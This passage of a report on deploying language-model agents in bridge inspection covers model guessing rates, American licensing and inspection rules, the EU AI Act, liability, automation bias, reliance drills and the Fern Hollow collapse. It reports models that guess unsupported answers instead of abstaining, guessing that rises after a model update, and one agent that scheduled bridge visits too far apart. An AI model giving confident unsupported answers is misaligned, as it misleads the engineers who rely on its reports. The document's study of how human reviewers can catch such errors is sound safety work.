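In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's models guessed much less in October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

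The rate leaves out correct answers, so it is easier to interpret when expressed as results per 100 questions. Claude's row is calculated from its overall score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude gave the most correct answers but also more than three times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Carbon's results are probably better for an inspection office, where someone can look up a missing fact. Argon made few errors but declined to answer half the questions.

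Models guess partly because many tests count only right answers, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. If a wrong answer instead loses c times as many points as a right answer gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c), which is 50% when the gain and loss are equal. If a wrong statement about a bridge does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

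These rates come from questions that the models answered from memory. An agent with access to bridge records should guess less, but it could still guess when a record is missing, so the choice of model matters even with a verifier. Suppose 1,000 questions concern missing records, the models guess at the rates in the test, and a verifier catches 95% of the unsupported answers. A model with a 59% rate would write 590 unsupported answers, and about 30 would get through. A model with a 4% rate would write 40, and two would get through.

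The rate can also change when a model is updated. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the test's questions and corrected others, so results from before and after are not strictly comparable. On the revised test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that accepted the newer model for its greater knowledge could also have received more guesses.

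An owner can use its own records to measure how often the agent guesses, by asking about bridges that do not exist, parts that a bridge does not have, and inspection reports that testers have temporarily removed. The agent would have to face about 300 such questions and guess on none to support a guessing rate below 1%. Testers should also include many questions that the records do answer, because a useless agent that declined every question would otherwise pass.

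## Finding out who must decide: engineering licences and the law

A recommendation that passes every check may still need a particular person's approval before anyone acts on it. In the United States, who that person is depends on the National Bridge Inspection Standards, a federal regulation that covers highway bridges on public roads, and on state licensing laws for engineers. Officials wrote most of these rules without language-model agents in mind, so an owner has to work out for each task whether an agent may prepare the work, perform it or sign it.

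### What the American inspection rules require

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Inspection procedures*, a qualified team leader must be at the bridge and actively participate throughout every routine, in-depth, underwater and hands-on inspection. The team leader does not need an engineering licence. CustomsMobile's *Qualifications of personnel*, a copy of a related rule, lists four ways to qualify. For example, a licensed engineer needs six months of inspection experience, while someone with no licence or degree needs five years. Every team leader must also complete a training course and score at least 70% on its test. A language model might well pass the test, but it could not meet the other requirements.

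The rule for load ratings is stricter, because a registered professional engineer must perform or directly supervise them. TxDOT's *Qualifications and Responsibilities of Bridge Inspection Personnel* requires that engineer to hold a Texas licence, so a supplier from outside Texas can't provide the supervision unless someone on its staff holds one.

The table applies the main rules to an agent. The last column is an interpretation, because the rules do not mention agents.

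| Work | Who is responsible | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine or hands-on inspection | Team leader at the bridge | Prepare: collect records, sort photographs, draft the report |
| Load rating | Registered professional engineer | Perform the calculation under the engineer's direct supervision |
| Screening permit requests for heavy trucks | Agency, using tools based on real modelling of its bridges | Run the approved tool |
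| Quality control | Someone other than the author | Prepare: list possible errors for the reviewer |
| Closing a bridge | Owner, following its written criteria | Prepare: compare the latest data with the criteria and alert the owner |

An agent cannot sign any of this work, because the rules assign responsibility to people and public agencies.

The rules also set deadlines that an agent could help to beat. When a change in a bridge's condition calls for a new load rating, the engineer must finish it as soon as practical and within three months. The owner then has up to 30 days to put up any new weight-limit signs. Trucks too heavy for a rusted beam could therefore cross it for about four months without anyone missing a final deadline. An agent that prepared the calculation overnight could remove much of that wait, even if the engineer spent a day checking it.

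The quality-control rule requires a second person, but a reviewer who asks the agent to check its own draft adds little. The reviewer should work from the photographs and field notes instead.

It is less clear how the rule on critical findings applies. A state must notify FHWA within 24 hours of discovering a problem that closes all or part of a bridge on the National Highway System, the country's main routes. The same deadline applies if a nonredundant steel tension member on such a bridge is rated 3 or below. If an agent flags a crack on Friday evening and nobody opens the message until Monday, the rule does not settle which day the state discovered the crack. An owner should therefore decide in advance who receives these messages at night and on weekends.

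### Federal guidance on drones and AI

FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) allows proven technologies to "supplement but not supplant" inspection staff and methods. A drone, for example, cannot tap concrete with a hammer, and if its photographs show a worrying change, an inspector must investigate by touch. ENR notes that the team leader must also stay on site throughout a drone-assisted inspection.

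This guidance is not legally binding, but FHWA took the same position when it issued the current rules in its *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022). It advised owners who want to try an emerging method to inspect the bridge with proven methods too, and perhaps compare the results. If the emerging method is an agent, that comparison would also produce the test data that most suppliers lack.

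Sonar is a useful precedent for giving a technology a larger role. FHWA published a study of underwater imaging in 2018 and now accepts sonar for the first, more general level of an underwater inspection. A diver must still carry out the second level, because the study found that sonar had not been shown to identify some smaller features that matter to a bridge's condition. Agents could gain acceptance the same way, one task at a time, but each task would need a comparable study.

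Federal guidance on AI itself is still limited. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) covers the department's own staff, not state bridge inspectors. FHWA is setting up a centre to produce playbooks and reference systems and to help with procurement, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence* (2026). These could be useful to owners, but they will not change who is responsible for an inspection.

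### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

State licensing law also governs how an engineer reaches a decision. Licensed engineers certify drawings, calculations and reports by signing and sealing them. They may do so only if they were in responsible charge of the work, meaning that they directed it and are accountable for it.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the work is not enough. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) describes a similar rule in North Carolina, where the engineer must directly control the work, have authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about it.

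Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who carefully reads and stamps an agent's finished load rating was not in responsible charge. To meet the definition, the engineer could choose the method, decide which drawings and rust measurements to use, limit what the agent may assume, and look at the intermediate results. An agent that stops for these decisions is therefore easier to use properly than one that delivers only a finished answer, even when both give the same number.

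In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board holds engineers completely responsible for their work, however much of it AI did. Engineers must also keep detailed records, including calculations, inputs and outputs, to show that they were in responsible charge. Before buying an agent, an owner should check that it saves these records in a form the engineer can keep after the contract ends.

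### What the professional societies concluded

NSPE's opinion, also printed in its magazine as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), concerns an environmental engineer who used AI for two jobs after a supervisor who had been a trusted reviewer retired. The engineer had AI write the first draft of a report on groundwater pollution, then checked the key facts against journal articles. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce a set of design documents, and gave them only a cursory review. The client found that the design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

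The society's ethics board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It found the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked it thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into an open AI service without permission and had left out technical citations. The board found the handling of the design documents unethical because the engineer had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge.

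The board compared directing AI to directing an intern. An engineer should set guidelines and limits for the AI, challenge its recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it. The board also drew on an earlier case about a CD-ROM whose seller promised that buyers with no experience could design a highway. It had concluded then that technology must not replace engineering judgement.

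The opinion is less clear about disclosure. According to its discussion, AI shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but according to its conclusion, there is no duty to do so unless the contract requires it. An owner who wants to know when a consultant uses an agent should therefore require disclosure in the contract. The contract should also specify where the consultant may upload bridge drawings and inspection reports.

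In July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted *Policy Statement 573*, which holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design, construction, operation and maintenance. ASCE's two main reasons are that AI cannot be held accountable and that it cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement.

Only the second reason depends on what AI can do, and models have improved greatly since 2024. The first reason, accountability, would apply even to an agent that calculated load ratings better than any engineer, because it would still have no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. ASCE represents the engineers whose role the policy protects, but the accountability argument is sound regardless.

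### Whether a bridge agent is high-risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not name bridges. The European Commission says failures in the systems this category covers could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy.

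Under the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 amendments clarified that a component qualifies when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks.

On a broad reading, a bridge-maintenance agent is high-risk because road traffic cannot operate safely on a failing bridge, inspection is meant to prevent collapse, and an agent that missed a crack could endanger everyone who crosses. On a narrow reading, the high-risk category covers the control of traffic, such as signals and lane closures, but not the upkeep of the structures that carry it. That reading would exclude an agent that ranks repairs for next year's budget, especially if engineers make the final decision.

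The narrow reading seems more convincing for an agent that drafts reports or ranks repairs, and the broad reading for one that closes a lane when a sensor triggers an alarm. Many products fall between these. The supplier's description also matters, because the Act defines intended purpose partly by the instructions and advertising. A supplier that promises to prevent collapses will find it harder to argue that its agent has no safety function.

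Water systems have a clearer link to the category. The Act's introductory text gives monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, so a leak-finding agent could be covered if its purpose includes protecting people or the supply. A system in a listed category can still be exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An agent that only copies old inspection ratings into a table might be exempt.

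The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss road traffic and water supply separately. The Commission notes that its examples are not exhaustive, so an agent that isn't among them may still be high-risk. An owner should ask the supplier to classify the agent in writing and give reasons.

If the agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it. A separate article requires the organisation using the agent to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

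Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. An agent could close a lane by itself if a trained operator could monitor the agent and reverse the closure. The American rules instead specify who must do the work and contain little about software design.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is already in force. An owner signing a multi-year contract now should require the supplier to meet the duties by 2 December 2027 if the agent turns out to be high-risk.

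### Japan, China and the United Kingdom

Japan gives inspectors more freedom to substitute technology than the United States does. Since 2014, road authorities there have had to inspect bridges at least two metres long every five years, normally by eye at close range. The transport ministry's 2019 guidelines let inspectors use another method for some parts if they judge that it supports an equally good diagnosis. A drone could therefore replace the close look at a high beam, but a qualified person would still decide whether its pictures were good enough and would still diagnose the bridge.

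China's policy is mainly about speeding up adoption. In September 2025, seven government departments issued guidelines with a timetable for using AI in transport, and a 2026 action plan aims for more than 100 pilot projects, according to Global Times. Its report mentions no rule on who must approve an agent's recommendation. At the Guandu Yellow River Bridge in Henan, which has had its own drone unit since March 2025, the drones work alongside road officials and maintenance crews.

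In the United Kingdom, CS 450, the standard for inspecting trunk-road structures, calls for a principal inspection within touching distance, normally every six years. Drone photographs alone would not ordinarily meet this requirement. The standard does not specifically address language-model agents.

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong or ignored

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's load rating, the rating is too high, and a truck damages the bridge. In the United States, a negligence claim usually depends on whether the engineer took the care a competent engineer would have taken, and whether a lack of care caused the damage. Signing does not make the engineer liable for every error, but "the agent calculated it" is a weak defence for someone whose licence requires control of the calculation. An engineer who chose the inputs and checked the result by another method would have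 a much stronger defence.

Suppose the agent correctly warns of a crack and the engineer dismisses the warning. The same test applies, but hindsight makes the engineer's decision look worse. Most sensor alarms are false, but after a collapse everyone will notice the one correct warning in the log and may overlook the rest. This could push engineers to follow every recommendation, including the bad ones. To guard against this, engineers who reject a warning should briefly record why, along with any check they made. An engineer who dismissed the warning without reading it will have little defence.

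Engineers do not always pay the damages for their own mistakes. When engineers at the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service are negligent in work they seal as part of their jobs, the federal government alone is responsible for the damages, according to the agency's *Professional Registration and Signature on Design Documents*. A private consultant may depend on the firm's insurance. Licensing boards can also act separately from the courts. North Carolina's board, for example, can restrict an engineer's area of practice or require another examination.

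Suppliers often limit their liability by contract, so an owner should read the contract before relying on the accuracy a supplier promises. A 2024 European Union directive, which treats software as a product, makes it easier for injured people to claim against the supplier. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective inspection software could then seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the defect caused the injury.

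### How much one signature can carry

These rules usually rely on one engineer's signature, which can be a poor safeguard when an agent works quickly. If an agent prepares 40 load ratings a day, an engineer working eight hours has 12 minutes to approve each one. That is too little time to direct the work, or even to check the inputs properly. The signature would mainly determine who is blamed for a mistake, although the supplier that wrote the software and the manager who set the workload may have had more power than the engineer to prevent it.

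The usual reply is that dividing responsibility would be worse, because each person may assume that someone else has checked. FHWA's experience supports this. It had proposed letting an agency have several program managers, the officials who run bridge inspection, but required one person to have overall responsibility after comments showed that the proposal was confusing. FHWA has also seen unclear agreements between neighbouring states delay inspections of the bridges they share, so it now requires written agreements. A state remains responsible for inspections that it delegates to a city or hires a consultant to do.

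The reply is right that someone must answer for the whole result, but the engineer would still have only 12 minutes. The federal rules already suggest a better arrangement by giving separate duties to a team leader, a load-rating engineer, a reviewer and a program manager. An owner can divide responsibility for an agent's work in the same way, naming one person to answer for each kind of output and another to answer for the software and its records. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) would go further and hold people who develop or oversee safety-critical AI to the same standards as licensed engineers.

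ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) argues that engineering firms must manage their organisation's capability as well as the technology. For load ratings, that means limiting how many an engineer may approve in a day. If a proper check takes an hour, the limit is eight, even if the agent can prepare 40. The engineer also needs the authority to reject a rating even when the project is late.

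## Arranging human review that catches mistakes

An engineer who signs off on an agent's work is answerable for it, but the signature makes a bridge safer only if the engineer notices when the agent is wrong. Engineers can miss mistakes because of automation bias, which is trusting a machine too readily, and because people tend to overlook things that rarely occur. A good agent strengthens both tendencies, since its advice is usually right and its mistakes are rare.

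### Inspectors working with AI suggestions

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises the research, calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. An inspector makes an error of commission by sending a crew to repair a shadow that the software labelled as a crack, and an error of omission by walking past a real crack that the software left unmarked. Omissions are usually worse on a bridge because nobody is sent to the missed crack, whereas a crew sent to repair a shadow will discover the mistake on arrival.

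Few experiments have tested this on structures. In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people search a virtual bridge from a drone's viewpoint. In some trials, boxes or outlines marked suspected targets. The marks were deliberately imperfect, with 60% hits, 20% false alarms and 20% misses. People found more targets with two of the three styles of mark than with no marks, but the number they missed did not fall significantly. Van Dam and colleagues did not report separate results for targets the software left unmarked, which is where omissions would appear.

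*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) compared simulated drone inspections with no AI and with an AI that was right 80% of the time. It found that inspectors' vigilance and how they scanned the picture influenced performance in both conditions. *Human Computer Interaction Design for Assisted Bridge Inspections via Augmented Reality*, a study from Virginia Tech, found that more automated crack measurement saved time and effort but increased measurement errors. Users preferred versions that let them correct the software.

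In Japan, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* that software should only mark possible cracks, while inspectors measure them and judge the bridge's condition. On six test images, the software found between 53% and 70% of the labelled crack pixels, though it rarely missed a whole continuous crack. The researchers want inspectors to spend less time searching the entire deck and more time checking the marked places. This would spare inspectors tedious work, but an inspector who stops searching elsewhere will miss whatever the software missed. The team's planned trials with working inspectors should count the cracks found in unmarked areas.

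### How often people follow wrong advice

Medical imaging has better evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
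|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI reported a bulging artery that was not there, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63%, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

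The effect looks much smaller in experiments where people give their own answer before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 29 others, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but it made their errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. It counted 9.0% of answers as automation bias in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

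These percentages cannot be compared directly with the radiologists' results, because the tasks differ and the 7% includes cases where the AI was right. Still, *Trusting the Tool* cites other research in which deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. An owner can have an engineer record a rating or a repair decision before opening the agent's recommendation.

A review screen should show the photographs and records first, and the agent's conclusion later. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing raters the AI's judgement together with its evidence and reasoning significantly lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Assistance that left out the judgement did not significantly lower it.

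Rejecting a recommendation should also take no more effort than approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Software that requires a written explanation for rejection but only one click for approval encourages reviewers to approve.

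Bridge engineers may be better at catching an AI's mistakes than many participants in these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because they had more reason to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases caught most of an AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them.

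### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of cases, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. The effect was, on average, no smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the true average may be lower than the published one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind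 wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as an agent improves. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch half, so ten get through. A better agent makes only two errors, but the reviewers now expect none and catch 30%, so 1.4 get through on average. The owner is much better off with the improved agent, but reviewers now catch an average of only 0.6 errors instead of ten, for about the same amount of work.

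### The Swedish mammography trial

Bridge inspection has no evidence comparable to what now exists for breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them look for cancers.

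Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which show what the screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates imply that screening with AI detected about 340 cancers and missed about 82, while screening without it detected about 260 and missed about 93. So most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening. The trial gives much weaker evidence that screening with AI missed fewer dangerous cancers.

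Bridge researchers can copy the trial's method by assigning the work at random, comparing the agent with normal practice, counting false alarms and following up the cases that both groups cleared. The trial also shows that software can direct human effort where it is needed without raising the false alarm rate.

The 80.5% figure does not apply to bridge inspection. The Swedish software did one task on standardised images, whereas a bridge agent may read photographs, reports and sensor data and then recommend a repair. A missed cancer often produces symptoms within two years, but the first cracks in the Hernando de Soto Bridge went undetected for decades. A bridge trial would therefore need close inspection or ultrasonic tests to find what each group had missed.

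The study would also have to be large. Reliably telling a detection rate of 80.5% from one of 73.8% takes about 600 real cracks in each group. If one bridge in 20 had a suitable crack, each group would need 12,000 bridges. Researchers could use fewer bridges by sending two teams to each one, one with the agent and one without.

### A thousand recommendations a month

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 2% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 20 errors, ten get through.

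That catch rate could come from a mix of careful and quick checks. Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a quick one takes two minutes and catches 30%. The reviewers carefully check 400 randomly chosen recommendations and quickly check the other 600. They catch 6.4 errors in the first group and 3.6 in the second, for a total of ten. The table shows how other arrangements would change the result. The rates are assumptions, which an owner should replace with its own measurements.

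| Arrangement | Hours a month | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 33 | 14 |
| 400 careful checks chosen at random, quick look at the rest | 120 | 10 |
| Same, with 40 planted errors that raise the catch rate of quick looks to 45% | 125 | 8 |
| Same as the second row, with a blind first judgement that raises the catch rate of careful checks to 95% and adds 10 minutes to each | 187 | 9 |
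| Careful check of everything | 250 | 4 |

A blind first judgement catches few errors here because it applies to only 400 recommendations, which contain eight of the errors. It would be more useful for a small group of high-risk decisions. Review time has the largest effect, but only if reviewers spend it checking. In the Purdue crack test, extra time alone helped only a little.

The owner should also count correct recommendations that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 2% of the 980 correct recommendations, the owner loses about 20 of them, some of which may be warnings.

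### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes is to plant errors and count how many they find. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this as a standard practice for organisations that rely on AI advice. Airports already do something similar. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners when they have found one (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). American screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

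Planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In an earlier set of experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets were the only one of seven remedies that improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms. Neither forcing people to work more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped.

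The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting wrong bridge numbers would therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a missing load. An owner should plant errors modelled on the agent's past mistakes, such as an outdated report, a confused unit or a defect left out of a summary. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions need particular attention because, according to the same review, they may be especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

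Reviewers should learn promptly which planted errors they missed, but they probably shouldn't get feedback after every ordinary case. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made the low-prevalence effect stronger, perhaps because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The software must also keep planted errors out of the real bridge database and block any work order based on them.

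A month's results give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors in a month, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If they find 96 of 120 over a year, the range narrows to between 72% and 87%.

A second reviewer can help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose two engineers check the same recommendations separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first engineer found six of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of about 60%. The total is therefore probably about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The two lists together contain 16 errors, which leaves about four undiscovered. More will remain if both engineers tend to overlook the same things.

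### Who approves each step

Reviewers should spend their time on steps that are hard to reverse or whose errors tend to go unnoticed. The table applies this principle to six typical steps, within the limits set by licensing law and inspection rules.

| Step | How reversible | How soon an error would show | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a record | Completely | Within minutes, if someone opens the record | Nobody in advance; a verifier checks the bridge number |
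| Drafting a report | Completely, until someone issues it | During review if a statement is false; perhaps years later if a defect is missing | Inspection team leader |
| Changing a rating | Staff can restore the old rating, but perhaps not the budget decisions based on the new one | Often at the next inspection, up to two years later | Team leader, then a second reviewer |
| Postponing an inspection | The date can change back, but damage may grow in the meantime | At the delayed inspection, or when something fails | Program manager, after an engineer's blind first judgement |
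| Lowering a load limit | Easily | Within days if the limit is too low, because truck operators complain; perhaps never if it is still too high | Load-rating engineer |
| Closing a lane | Within hours | Almost at once if the closure was unnecessary | Engineer on duty, with separate rules for emergencies |

Even a cautious step, such as lowering a bridge's load limit, needs a proper check. If an agent lowers the limit by too little, trucks that are too heavy for the bridge can still cross it while everyone believes the problem has been dealt with.

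Postponing an inspection deserves stricter review than bringing one forward. If the agent wrongly brings an inspection forward, the owner pays for an unnecessary visit, and the inspectors discover the mistake when they arrive. If it wrongly postpones one, nobody checks the bridge at the time when the mistake would have been found, so the agent's record still looks good.

Undetected damage can also cost far more than a visit. Suppose a visit costs $5,000 and undetected damage would cost $5 million. Postponing the visit saves money on average only if the visit has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the damage. Neither the agent nor the engineer can usually estimate such a small probability with confidence. Agents can leave too long between visits, as the Connecticut ranking agent did for bridges vulnerable to scour.

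When the agent makes no recommendation for a bridge, work can be delayed just as if the agent had postponed it, but the case doesn't appear in any reviewer's queue. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of these bridges.

### Whether review cancels the savings

If engineers have to check everything an agent does, the agent saves time only when checking a result is faster than producing it. The saving can still be large. The IBM maintenance study estimated that manual work takes about 25 minutes per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 417 hours by hand, compared with 250 hours to carefully check every recommendation from an agent.

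Risk-based review can make better use of reviewers' time. In the earlier example, suppose the 400 recommendations with the highest risk contain 14 of the 20 errors. If reviewers check those carefully and glance at the rest, they catch 13 errors instead of ten in the same 120 hours. Adding both planted errors and blind first judgements would take about 195 hours in total and leave four errors uncaught, the same number as carefully checking everything.

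Fixed rules should send certain cases to careful review, such as every postponement and every finding on a nonredundant steel member. The agent should not decide on its own which cases are risky, because it may be confident and wrong. Sending its least certain cases to people also works less well than it seems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases. The AI was wrong in 76 of them, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not. Reviewers should therefore make their own judgement on the agent's least certain cases before they see its answer.

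Random sampling of the low-risk cases can reveal that something has gone wrong with the agent as a whole. If engineers carefully check 100 of the 600, they will not correct errors in the other 500. But suppose a software update raises the error rate to 10%, and engineers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check. A sample of 36 then has a 95% chance of exposing at least one error, and the owner can stop the agent and recheck the whole batch.

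All of this requires enough staff. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, argues that human oversight fails when it is "specified without being sized", and that owners should state review capacity as a number against the volume of work. Two engineers who can each give 50 hours a month to review would be 20 hours short of the 120 in the example. The owner then has to hire another reviewer, accept fewer recommendations or knowingly let more errors through.

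### Keeping inspectors' own skill

Reviewers can catch an agent's mistakes only if they know what a good inspection would have found, and they may lose that ability when software does most of the inspecting. A warning comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures performed without AI before and after doctors started using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences between the patients or other changes over time could explain part of the fall, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on loss of skill as scarce.

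If crack detection declined by the same proportion, an inspector who used to find 65 of 100 cracks would find about 51. If the inspector worked with an agent that independently finds half of the cracks, the number they found together would drop from about 82 to 76. The loss would be much greater whenever the agent was unavailable or could not recognise a type of crack.

Years on the job are a poor measure of skill at finding cracks, since more experienced inspectors did no better in the Purdue test. An owner should therefore test inspectors on known cracks before introducing an agent, then repeat the test each year without the agent's help. Otherwise the owner can't tell whether the inspectors' skill has declined or was never high.

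Inspectors also need regular practice working without the agent. An owner could have them inspect one bridge in ten unaided, choosing the bridges at random and changing them each cycle. The agent would analyse the same bridges separately, so comparing the results would also show what the inspector and the agent had each missed. New inspectors should probably do more of their early work unaided, because in the medical studies the least experienced people were the most easily misled. This matters in Japan, where Murata and colleagues expect there to be fewer experienced inspectors as bridges age, with about 65% of bridges over 50 years old by 2035. An agent could help less experienced inspectors learn if it showed its marks only after they had searched the surface themselves.

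## Making sure a warning leads to a repair or a closure

Inspectors can find a defect and engineers can confirm it without anyone repairing the bridge. In Pittsburgh, inspectors reported holes in the legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge for more than 16 years before it collapsed. Because the city already had these reports, an agent that was better at spotting rust would have given it little new information.

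### Sixteen years of warnings at Fern Hollow

The bridge carried Forbes Avenue over a park on two steel girders, each resting on a pair of sloping legs. Early on 28 January 2022 it fell about 100 feet with a bus and four other vehicles on it, and another vehicle then drove off the broken end. Two people were seriously injured, but nobody died.

*Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, traces the collapse to a steel plate near the foot of one leg. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust only if it can dry out. Clogged drains sent water down the legs, where it collected with debris. The plate was originally three-quarters of an inch thick, but corrosion had left less than a tenth of an inch over much of its area.

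| Year | What the records contain | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A hole of 2 by 4 inches in the southwest leg | No repair |
| 2007 | Advice to reinforce the leg's rusted stiffeners (ribs that keep its plates from buckling) within 24 months | No repair; inspectors repeated the advice in nearly every report until 2021 |
| 2009 | A plan to coat the lower legs against rust | The city postponed the work, and investigators found no sign that anyone did it |
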